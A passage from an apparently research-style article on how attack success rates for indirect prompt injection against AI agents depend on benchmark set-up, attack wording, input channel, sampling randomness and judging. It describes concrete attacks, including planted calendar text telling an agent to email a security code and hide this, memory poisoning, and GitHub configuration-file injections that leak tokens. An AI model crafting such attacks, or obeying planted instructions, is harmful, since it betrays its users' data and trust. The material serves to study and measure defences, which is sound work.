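# Measuring how easily AI agents are hijacked when results depend on wording, chance and model version

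## What an attack success rate on an agent measures

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. The user gives it a task. The model picks a tool, conventional software runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model uses that text to pick its next step, repeating this until the task is done. Much of the returned text comes from other people, such as whoever sent the email, runs the web page or uploaded the file. An attacker who can add a few lines to one of these sources can plant instructions there, hoping that the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. This is called indirect prompt injection. If the agent carries out the attacker's task, the attacker has hijacked it.

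Testers usually report an agent's vulnerability to hijacking as a single number, the attack success rate (ASR). It is the result of one particular test that involves many choices, though readers tend to take it for a fact about the model, like its size or price.

### Why agents follow strangers' instructions

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, explains that current agents generally need the developer's trusted instructions and the material for the task combined into one input. An email that contains instructions therefore reaches the model in the same input as the instructions the model is supposed to obey, which leaves the agent open to hijacking.

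Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the visitor's input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no place for such a barrier. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. In one of the article's examples, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it.

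To defend against prompt injection, developers can train a model to give priority to its real instructions, mark outside text as data, or run a detector over that text. David C thinks all of these try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, and that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. If that is right, the practical question is how often attacks on an agent succeed, which is why people measure a success rate.

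### One scenario from start to finish

Much of this measurement uses AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test with four simulated environments. Workspace has email, a calendar and cloud files. Slack has team messages and web pages. Travel has flights, hotels, restaurants and car rentals, and Banking has bills and transactions. Each environment comes with invented data and with tools that read or change it.

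A scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, which AgentDojo calls the injection task. In one Workspace scenario, the user wants to know how many appointments they have on 15 May 2024, with a summary of each. The attacker wants the agent to find a security code in the user's inbox and email it to an outside address. The test software puts the attack text into a placeholder in data that the agent has to fetch for the user's task, in this case the calendar.

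The agent then calls the calendar tool and gets back the day's appointments together with the planted text. If it resists the attack, it summarises the appointments and stops. If it is hijacked, it searches the inbox, sends the code to the attacker and perhaps also answers the question about the appointments, so that the user notices nothing. Afterwards, a short program checks the state of the environment to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved, and another checks whether the agent did the user's task correctly. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred programs to a language model as the judge because a text that can hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

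AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. This produced 629 scenarios in the 2024 version, with 240 in Workspace, 105 in Slack, 140 in Travel and 144 in Banking. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 scenarios, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. With N scenarios, and y set to 1 for a scenario where that happens and 0 where it does not,

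ASR = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N.

For OpenAI's GPT-4o, Debenedetti and colleagues reported 47.69%, or 300 scenarios out of 629. Averages like this combine very different success rates. Attacks on GPT-4o in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controls much of what the tools return there. One injection task in Travel, which required booking an expensive hotel and emailing out personal information, never succeeded. The formula also gives every scenario the same weight, regardless of the damage. CAISI illustrated this with five injection tasks that had an average success rate of 57%. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, while another was stealing the user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom.

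### The rate belongs to a whole set-up

Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a reimplementation in a public collection of tests, repeated the GPT-4o measurement in June 2025 with the same dated version of the model and the same style of attack. It got 31.4%, about 16 points lower. The software running the agent was different, and so were some of the tasks. US AISI's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, an extension that CAISI built under its earlier name, had repaired faulty tasks, dropped some poor ones and added new ones. Workspace now had fourteen injection tasks, up from six in the 2024 version, which gives that environment much more weight in the average. The published results don't separate the effects of these changes. The difference isn't always that large, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two implementations nearly agreed, at 7.31% and 8.5%.

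Where the attack text sits can matter far more. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo and put identical text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which the model sees before it chooses a tool. They kept everything else fixed, including the check for success. The attack success rate on Gemini-3-Flash rose from 8.8% with the text in the output to 74.6% with it in the description, while the rate on GPT-4.1 fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 swapped order, so which of two models looked safer often depended on the test. Most models changed less than these two. Testing only tool outputs understated the higher of a model's two rates by a median of 1.4 points and an average of 9.1, with a few models accounting for most of that average.

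An attack success rate also depends on the software around the model, including any safeguards. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, the rate was 8.0% without added safeguards, 7.6% with an older set and 1.4% with an improved set.

In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect from the agent framework, the program that gives a model its tools and passes messages to and from it. They measured attack success rates against Claude Sonnet 4.6 of 40.0% in a framework called OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot, and concluded that safety depends on the model and framework together. The conclusion is plausible, but these numbers support it only weakly. The benchmark has 120 cases, but the percentages for NemoClaw and Nanobot match whole numbers of cases out of 72, so the three frameworks may not have been tested on the same cases. With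 samples this small, the 8.6-point gap between the lowest and highest rates could also be due to chance.

Even when the model, software and attacks are fixed, the tester's choice of what to count can change the attack success rate about fourfold. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, and 8,648 attacks succeeded. The organisers divide successes by attempts, which gives a rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions gives 12.8%. The share of models successfully attacked at least once was 100%, which is the figure that CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming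 Competition* puts first.

That competition also judged attacks more strictly than AgentDojo does. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. A program checked that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second judge scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included concealing the attack from the user. If an agent emailed out the security code and then mentioned doing so in its reply, the attack would count as a success in AgentDojo but as a failure in most of the competition's scenarios.

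Under these rules, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of the 13 models, 0.5%. Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted the competition, also runs a benchmark of strong attacks. On that benchmark, a single attack succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. I don't think either figure is wrong.

The competition's denominator includes every weak first draft by several hundred people, while the benchmark starts from attacks already known to be strong. Rates for newer models also differ between tests. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports attack success rates of 0% over 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% on a Gray Swan test that allows 15 attempts.

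A rate therefore needs a good deal of small print before anyone can use it:

- the exact version of the model
- the software around the model, including any safeguards
- the scenarios, and where in them the attack text sits
- the wording of the attack
- the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each next word
- the number of attempts, and how the tester combines them
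- the judge

Some of these details matter more than they appear to. Sakib and colleagues set the temperature to zero, for instance, while Wei and colleagues ran each case three times and recorded the majority outcome. Under a majority rule, an attack that works once in three runs counts as a failure, though an attacker who needs to succeed only once would count it as a success.

### Estimates and estimands

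Statisticians distinguish an estimate, the figure a study produces, from an estimand, the exact quantity that figure is meant to estimate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to explain what goes wrong when people compare attack success rates. Its evidence comes from jailbreaks of chat models, which are attempts to get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests, and not from agents. The argument also applies to agents, because their attack success rates have the same components.

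Chouldechova and colleagues explain this with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial. Calling the new treatment better is a claim about future patients, and it depends on the two percentages being good estimates of survival in that wider group. Now suppose the researchers had followed patients on the new treatment for two years and the others for three. More people survive two years than three under almost any treatment, so the comparison would not show which treatment is better, and enrolling more patients would not help. Chouldechova and colleagues found that comparisons of attack success rates often have the same flaw.

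They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. One is conceptual coherence, which means that it must make sense to compare the estimands. To check this, a tester has to write down what counts as success, which attacker goals the rate covers, what the attacker knows and can do, and how single results add up to a total. The 0.5% and 4.7% for Opus 4.5 don't meet this condition, since one is a rate per attempt by a mixed crowd and the other is a rate per strong attack.

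The other condition is measurement validity, meaning that each rate must actually measure its estimand. A faulty check or an unreliable judge can undermine this, and so can a model's lack of capability. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection works. In the 2024 AgentDojo results, Command R+ had an attack success rate of 0.95%, far below GPT-4o's, but it also completed only about a quarter of the user tasks when nobody was attacking it, against 69% for GPT-4o. The 0.95% may be a fair estimate of how often attackers get what they want from this agent, but it is nearly useless as a measure of how well the model tells its user's instructions from a stranger's.

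A tester also has to decide how far to generalize the result beyond the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates a system's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The paper covers ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, but testers face the same choice with attacks. An agent's attack success rate on AgentDojo's own scenarios is one estimand. The rate across all scenarios of that kind is another, and its estimate is more uncertain. The rate in a company's real inbox is a third, and a benchmark helps estimate it only to the extent that its scenarios and attacks resemble what arrives there.

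Suppose two testers run the same 200 scenarios on a model sold under the same name, using the same software and the same program as judge. In March, the first tester uses a published attack text, sets the temperature to zero and runs each scenario once. The agent carries out the attacker's task in 10 scenarios, so the tester reports 5%. In September, after the developer has updated the model, the second tester writes a new attack text, leaves the temperature at its normal setting and allows ten attempts per scenario, counting the attack as successful if any attempt works. It succeeds in 80 scenarios, so this tester reports 40%. Both calculated their rates correctly, but nobody can tell from the two totals how much of the 35-point gap comes from each of the wording, chance, the extra attempts and the new model version. Separating these effects requires tests that change one of them at a time.

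## How the wording of an attack changes the result

The wording of an attack is the easiest part of a test to change. A tester can keep the same model, software, scenario and judge, and replace only the sentences that the attacker has planted. Researchers had already found that rephrasing or reformatting an ordinary question can change a language model's score. Rewording an attack on an agent can change its success rate much more, from near zero to near 100%, but in some tests it makes no difference.

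### Kinds of rewording

The smallest changes are typographical, such as capital letters, line breaks or a separator before the attack text, and they don't change what the attack asks the agent to do. Synonyms usually don't either, but two words that are close in everyday speech can correspond to different tools, as "archive" and "delete" can for an email agent.

A change of register alters the tone, for instance from a command to a polite request or a passing remark. A remark that only mentions a fact may not ask the agent to do anything, in which case an agent that does nothing hasn't resisted an attack. Framing adds a story that explains, for example, who is speaking, why the request is urgent, or what should happen to the user's own task.

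Changing a few words of an attack can also change the attacker's goal. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated banking agent with planted text that asked it to email the user's personal data to an attacker, and varied which data the text requested. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded 93% of the time when the text listed data other than the password, and never when it asked for the password alone. Counting this gap as sensitivity to phrasing would be a mistake, because the two texts ask for different things. The gap probably exists because the developer trained the model to be careful with passwords.

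An editor could also accidentally change several of the nine properties on which prompt injections differ, as listed by Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) in *The Devil is in the Context*. These include whether a person can understand the text without decoding it, whether the instruction applies only under some condition, whether it concerns the user's topic, and whether the attacker wants the user's task finished or abandoned. They classify each attack together with the user's task, because the same sentence can be an attack in one scenario and a legitimate instruction in another. For example, if a document contains an instruction to send a finished report to some address, an agent that sends it has been hijacked if the user asked for a summary, but has done its job if the user asked it to carry out the document's steps.

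### Twenty wordings of one attack

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic of the wording experiments. It studied assistants that keep notes about the user from one conversation to the next. The attacker plants text in a document, hoping that the assistant will save a false fact about the user and act on it weeks later. In the wording experiment, an attack counted as a success if the assistant saved the false fact, whether or not it would have acted on it later.

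Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the request in five registers. They put each register into four structures, with or without a line imitating the end of the document and with or without a closing sentence, which made 20 variants. They ran every variant on the same 30 samples, half about the user's preferences or personal details and half about how an agent should do its work. They tested three models, for a total of 1,800 runs, all without any defence. The table gives the average success rate for each register.

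| Register | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request to save the fact | 95.8% | 97.5% | 24.2% |
| Urgent command | 94.2% | 97.5% | 14.2% |
| Conversational request to remember | 56.7% | 72.5% | 23.3% |
| Very short note | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Indirect remark | 3.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Structure mattered much less than register. Averaged over the registers, the success rates of the best and worst structures differed by 3.3 to 4.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and Pulipaka and colleagues call the structural framing largely irrelevant. But the averages may hide an effect, because most registers had success rates so close to 0% or 100% on Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 that structure could change little. The conversational register on Kimi K2.6 left more room for a difference, and its success rate ranged from 46.7% to 73.3% across structures (14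 to 22 successes out of 30), though chance could explain part of that gap.

A benchmark that used only one of the 20 variants could have produced very different results depending on which one it used. On Kimi K2.6, eight variants gave a rate of 90% or more and eight gave 13.3% or less. GPT-5.4 split the same way. The averages over all 20 variants were about 51% for Kimi K2.6 and 56% for GPT-5.4, but a tester who picked one variant at random would have had an 80% chance of finding the model almost defenceless or almost immune. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the results ranged from 0% to 30%.

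The choice of wording would also have affected how the models compare. With the very short note, all three models score under 5% and look about equally safe. With the direct request, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores more than 70 points lower than the other two. Which wording is more effective also depends on the model. The urgent command scored 37.5 points higher than the conversational request on Kimi K2.6 and 25 points higher on GPT-5.4, but 9 points lower on Claude Haiku 4.5.

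The two weakest registers, the short note and the remark, are the ones most likely to have changed the request as well as its wording. Whenever a model used its memory tool in this experiment, it saved the fact the attacker wanted, so every failed attack was a run in which the model didn't use the tool. That is what one would expect if the models often didn't read a short note or a remark as a request to save anything. A stricter test compares only the other three registers, which all explicitly ask for the same thing. Their averages range from 56.7% to 95.8% on Kimi K2.6, from 72.5% to 97.5% on GPT-5.4 and from 14.2% to 24.2% on Claude Haiku 4.5. A good part of the original spread may therefore come from whether the text asks at all, but on Kimi K2.6 a 39-point spread remains between different ways of asking.

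### Different wrappers around the same task

A tester can vary an attack's wording without changing what it asks for by keeping the attacker's task word for word and changing only the text around it. Alizadeh and colleagues did this with four templates from AgentDojo, using GPT-4o as the banking agent. One template is a polite message that claims to come from the user, addresses the model by name, and asks it to do the attacker's task before the user's. Two others order the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, and the last is just a to-do note.

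The polite message worked best. Alizadeh and colleagues calculated that an attacker who could use the most effective template for each task would do only 2.5 points better, so the other templates seldom worked where the polite message had failed.

They then varied the names in the polite message. The attack succeeded 12.69% of the time with generic words in place of names, 16.79% with the correct names of both user and model, and 11.1% with one wrong name. Getting the user's name right plausibly makes the message more convincing, but the test had only 16 user tasks, so a difference of four points may be due to a few scenarios. The templates also differ in more than wording. The polite message lets the agent finish the user's work, while an order to disregard instructions tells it to drop that work, and Chang and colleagues treat these as different kinds of attack.

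Orders to disregard instructions were even less effective in *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026). The experiments tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that writes no text. Other software gives Jev a description of the situation and a list of allowed actions, and Jev returns one action and a probability for every action on the list. Attack success rates on Jev don't carry over to ordinary agents, but the probabilities reveal small effects that a count of successes would miss.

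Wu and Lim combined 30 attacker goals with 17 user requests to make 510 cases, and ran every wording five times on each. The attacks came from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark in which an order to disregard instructions had made attacks on some agents stronger. On Jev, the plain request succeeded in 51 of 2,550 calls, or 2.0%. With a marker of importance in front, it succeeded in 2.2%. No attacks succeeded when they included an order to disregard previous instructions, with or without the marker. A conversational rewrite, which the researchers checked to make sure it kept every name, amount and argument, succeeded in 1.3%.

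The successes all came from one of the 30 attacker goals, a request to dispatch emergency services, so the fall from 2.0% to zero is less solid than a sample of 2,550 calls would normally make it. The probabilities are better evidence. The order to disregard instructions lowered the average probability of the attacker's action by 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.0), and by 2.0 points when the emergency goal is excluded.

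A small group of cases with large falls produced most of the average, and the rest hardly changed. That makes sense if the model was usually far from choosing the attacker's action. Wu and Lim had a program search for better wordings. In the 468 cases where Jev clearly preferred the safe action and the attack was a small part of a longer text, the search succeeded once. A test of two or three paraphrases in a scenario like that will find no effect of wording, but this does not show that wording has no effect on the model.

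Framing had even smaller effects on Jev. Wu and Lim preceded the attack with a sentence claiming that the material was related, or directly related, to what the user wanted. Compared with a neutral sentence, the weaker claim lowered the average probability by about 0.3 points and the stronger claim raised it by about the same amount. Before the analysis, they had set two points as the smallest effect that would matter.

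### When the input channel matters more

In another test, rewording the attack had no visible effect, but moving it to a different input had a large one. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that review proposed code changes on GitHub, a platform where programmers share and edit code. They ran the real review software on temporary projects of their own. An outsider can reach such an agent through the written description of a proposed change, or through a configuration file added to the change, which the agent's software loads as if the project's owners had written it.

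The original attacks on GitHub gave suspiciously uniform results, each succeeding in every repeated run or failing in every one. Isbarov and colleagues wondered whether a small rewording would break the attacks. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks for each channel, keeping the goal fixed while changing the phrasing, the order of the sections and the harmless text around the instruction. One attack aimed to leak an access token, and the other to make the reviewer overlook a security flaw. For both attacks, all ten paraphrases succeeded through the configuration file and all ten failed through the description.

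The configuration file has this power because Anthropic's review software instructs the model always to read and follow it, so an attacker doesn't have to convince the model that the text comes from someone in charge. In the description, the same request is just text from a stranger, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in this check, refused it in every phrasing tried.

The channel made no difference with some other models. Both attacks worked on GPT-4o-mini through either channel, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted them in both. The result also depended on the platform. The same text, planted in the description, failed to leak the token on GitHub and on GitLab, a similar service, but succeeded in five runs out of five with an agent on Hugging Face. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't keep strangers' text separate from its operator's instructions, but they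 didn't check.

The software around the model had an equally large effect in one of the memory experiments. Pulipaka and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with imitations of three companies' assistants, each with its own system prompt, memory tool and way of presenting documents. The same attack succeeded 97% of the time in the OpenAI-style set-up, 3% in the Anthropic-style one and 1% in the Google-style one.

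The paraphrase check on GitHub is small, covering two attacks, one workflow and one model, with a single run per paraphrase. By the method Isbarov and colleagues use for their error margins, an attack that succeeds ten times out of ten could have a true success rate as low as 72%, and one that fails all ten times could have a rate as high as 28%. A single model generated all the paraphrases, and the researchers don't report deliberately varying the register.

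That last point may explain why the two paraphrase experiments seem to disagree. If Pulipaka and colleagues had reworded only within their direct register, they would have seen rates between 93.3% and 100% on Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4. If they had reworded only the very short note, they would have seen 0% to 6.7%. In either case, they could have concluded that wording hardly matters. The large differences appeared when they moved between registers, which nobody has done with the GitHub attacks.

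### Who the model takes to be speaking

The software around a model tags each part of the model's input with the speaker's role, such as user or tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models identify the speaker largely from how the text sounds. On this account, a model gives text that sounds like a user the authority of a user, even when it is tagged as tool output.

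To test this, Ye and colleagues built "role probes". They made five versions of each passage of ordinary web text, each wrapped in a different role tag. Then they trained a simple classifier to identify a passage's tag from the model's internal activations. Because the text was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only how the tag affected those activations.

Next they wrapped real users' messages in tool tags and applied the classifier to them. If the models relied on tags, the classifier should have identified these messages as tool output. Across four open models, it gave them an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool output. Writing that sounded like a user's therefore had much the same effect inside the models as a user tag.

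Ye and colleagues wrapped 212 templates around one fixed command, which told an agent to send out a private file, and planted the results in web pages that the agent had to summarise. They measured how strongly the model represented the words of the command, without the template, as user text. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group that scored lowest on this measure and 70% of the time in the group that scored highest. Templates stating that the next text came from the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% on this measure. The wording around a command can therefore change how a model represents the command itself.

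This is good evidence that role perception predicts attack success, and somewhat weaker evidence that it causes it. A template might make the request clearer as well as more user-like, and clarity alone could make the agent comply. Role perception also predicted success among templates that declared the same role, so the declaration isn't the whole explanation.

Ye and colleagues tested style more directly, though on chat models rather than agents. They sent harmful requests together with fake reasoning written in the model's own style, and 61% succeeded. When they rewrote the reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate fell to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

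Role confusion fits several of the agent results. An explicit request to save something sounds more like a user than a passing remark does, and using the right names has the same effect. Role confusion explains less well why an order to disregard instructions should backfire. Ye and colleagues allow that a model may also resist attacks that it recognises from its training. Orders to disregard instructions are among the most familiar attacks, so this could be why they backfire, but none of these experiments tested it.

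Ye and colleagues expect resistance based on familiar patterns to break when an attacker finds a new phrasing, but in the GitHub test all 20 paraphrases in the description failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may keep track of sources better than the four models they probed, which had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, or the paraphrases may have been too close to familiar attacks. The success of the configuration file is easier to explain, because the software directed the model to treat the file as instructions.

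### Building a set of paraphrases

To measure the effect of wording, a tester has to fix the attack's goal first. A natural starting point is the outcome that the judge checks, such as a certain file reaching a certain address. The address, the file name and any amounts should then stay the same in every paraphrase, as they did in the audited rewrite by Wu and Lim, and so should the properties that Chang and colleagues list. A version that tells the agent to abandon the user's task, or to wait for some condition, belongs in a separate scenario.

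A collection of attacks can contain many different texts but little variety in goals. Chang and colleagues examined a public collection of 208,095 different attack texts and found that it was organised around four attack scenarios.

The meaning of each paraphrase should then be checked, preferably by people who haven't seen the results. They can read the text and write down the task it describes. If they can't name the attacker's task, the paraphrase should be discarded.

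A second check is to make the same request openly, as the real user. If the agent still doesn't carry it out, a failed attack isn't evidence that it resists hijacking. Pulipaka and colleagues did something similar for another purpose when they directly asked six models to save the attackers' false memories. Kimi K2.6 saved 97% of the memories meant to change an agent's actions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 56.5%, so it would have refused many of these requests no matter who made them.

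The tester should choose the registers before writing the paraphrases, then write several paraphrases in each. It also helps to use more than one writer or model, since a single author's paraphrases tend to resemble each other. Every paraphrase should run on the same scenarios, so that differences between scenarios aren't mistaken for differences between wordings. The number of paraphrases needed depends on how much the results vary.

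The report should give the rate for each register and the lowest and highest rates, as well as the average, because the average depends heavily on the mix of paraphrases. For Kimi K2.6, the average is about 51% over all five registers and about 82% over the three that ask explicitly. These averages estimate different quantities, and neither shows how often an attacker would succeed by testing wordings beforehand and using the best one.

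For that attacker, the highest rate is the better guide. But the best of 20 wordings on 30 samples probably came first partly by luck, so the tester should run it again on new scenarios before reporting its rate.

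## Chance in the model's answers and errors in the scoring

A tester can run the same scenario twice with the same attack wording and get different results, either because the agent behaved differently or because the judge scored the same behavior differently. More runs average out chance, but they don't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

### How chance enters a model's answers

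A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means that the token is more likely to come next. The software around the model turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random according to them. With scores z₁, z₂ and so on, and temperature T, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …).

Lowering the temperature makes an agent more consistent, but not necessarily safer. Suppose an agent has just read a calendar entry with planted instructions, and its next token will determine whether it summarises the appointments or searches the inbox for the attacker. If these are the only two possible tokens and "summarise" scores 2 points higher, the agent searches the inbox 12% of the time at temperature 1 and 2% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring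 token, so the attack never works, but it would work every time if "search" had the higher score.

The random draws come from a generator that repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a tester can therefore, in principle, repeat a run by fixing the seed, the model, its input, the settings and the arithmetic of the hardware. Testers who rent a model from a company usually can't control the hardware's arithmetic.

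### Why temperature zero doesn't remove it

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model computes its scores from huge numbers of such sums.

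Two identical requests can get slightly different token scores because of other users' traffic. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Many people blame parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that this is not the main cause, because a server that processes exactly the same set of requests twice normally gets exactly the same results. The differences in scores usually change nothing, but when the two best tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can decide which one ranks first, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes.

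The wording of repeated answers varies more for some models than for others. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A different wording often has no effect on a score, but sometimes it does. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences early in an answer can lead a reasoning model to a different chain of thought and change its accuracy. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites an earlier measurement in which changing only the serving software moved scores on ordinary benchmarks by up to 16.6 points. Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by keeping the order of additions the same for every batch,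 and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt this method. Testers who use a commercial model may be unable to tell whether its provider has adopted it.

### How small differences grow in an agent

One different word in an agent's output can change what the agent does, while in a chatbot's answer it may change only the phrasing. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-support agent gets the same message in several runs. It asks a clarifying question in one run, checks the account in another and passes the case to a human in a third. After that, the model reads different text in each run, so the runs differ more and more. If two runs had a 2% chance of diverging at each step, about a third of such pairs would diverge within 20 steps.

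The environment can also change between runs. Fixing the seed doesn't stop a live web page or database from changing, so one advantage of test environments with invented data is that they can be kept the same.

In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent to fill in forms on pages that another model simulated, and ran each version of the agent three times on the same 150 tasks. With no attack, a model judge found that the untrained agent completed 114, 110 and 113 tasks. The totals hardly moved because changes in opposite directions on individual tasks cancelled out. The agent completed 95 tasks in all three runs and failed 22 in all three, but had mixed results on the other 33, more than a fifth of the tasks.

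Totals aren't always so stable. In a real browser, with a program checking the submitted form, one partly trained version completed 60, 35 and 48 of the 150 tasks in three runs. A gap of 25 would be rare if chance affected each task independently. The gap may be because each run used a single seed for all the tasks, many of which are very similar, so the same unlucky draw could recur. Consistent with this, the worst run had the most episodes with a rejected action, 53 compared with 21 in the best run. If this is the reason, testers should give each scenario its own seed.

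Some attacks on agents, such as those of Isbarov and colleagues on GitHub, show no such variation. Results vary most by chance when the probability of success is near the middle of the range from 0 to 1.

### How often a verdict changes

The most detailed study of changing verdicts measured refusals of harmful requests, not hijackings. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 direct harmful requests, with no attack text around them, to four chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests for which the label changed at least once.

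| Model | All 20 answers | Five answers at temperature 0 | Five answers at temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The 18% to 28% in the first column is the share of requests for which at least one answer out of 20 differed from the rest, not an error rate, and it can only grow as a tester collects more answers. Many of the changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen merged the two, the average over the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The changes were also concentrated in certain topics. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, perhaps because the models' training gave them no clear rule to follow, while requests about self-harm almost always got the same verdict.

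A more useful figure for someone who can do only one run is how often a single answer gets the same label as the majority of the 20. This was 92.5% for Llama 3.1 8B when a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labeled the answers. When the temperature was fixed, a single answer matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

Larsen treats the majority result as the truth and concludes that a single test misclassifies about 7.5% of requests. This is reasonable for classifying individual requests, but it doesn't mean that the overall rate is wrong by 7.5 points. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of success in each of 100 scenarios. One run of each gives a total near 30%, which is correct on average. A majority vote over many runs gives 0%, because the attack fails more often than it succeeds in every scenario. Averaging the runs is therefore a better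 way to estimate an attack success rate than taking a majority vote.

Higher temperatures made verdicts less stable but didn't make these models more compliant. The share of fully compliant answers was lowest, at 3.0%, when the temperature was 1, though Larsen suspects that some answers had become less coherent.

An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues helps explain how stability can change when the average doesn't. They gave 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of sampling settings, and collected 49 answers to each request under each combination. The average success rate for a single try stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual requests changed a great deal. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one.

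For example, 20 requests out of 100 might always succeed at a low temperature while the other 80 never do. At a higher temperature, the 20 might succeed 60% of the time and the 80 might succeed 10% of the time. The average is 20% in both cases. A tester who tries each request once would see no difference, but an attacker who can retry has some chance with all 100 requests at the higher temperature.

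### Separating an attack's effect from noise

An agent under attack can fail at the user's task for reasons unrelated to the attack. One way to deal with this is to run every scenario with and without the attack and compare the pairs. Hashmi and colleagues did this with an attacking model that could plant one instruction per run on a simulated page. The attacker aimed to stop the agent from completing the user's task, so the judge scored whether that task got done, and the results measure disruption rather than hijacking.

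They compared 9,449 pairs, each with the same version of the agent, the same task and the same seed.

| | Task completed under attack | Task failed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task completed without attack | 48.9% | 29.1% |
| Task failed without attack | 5.5% | 16.6% |

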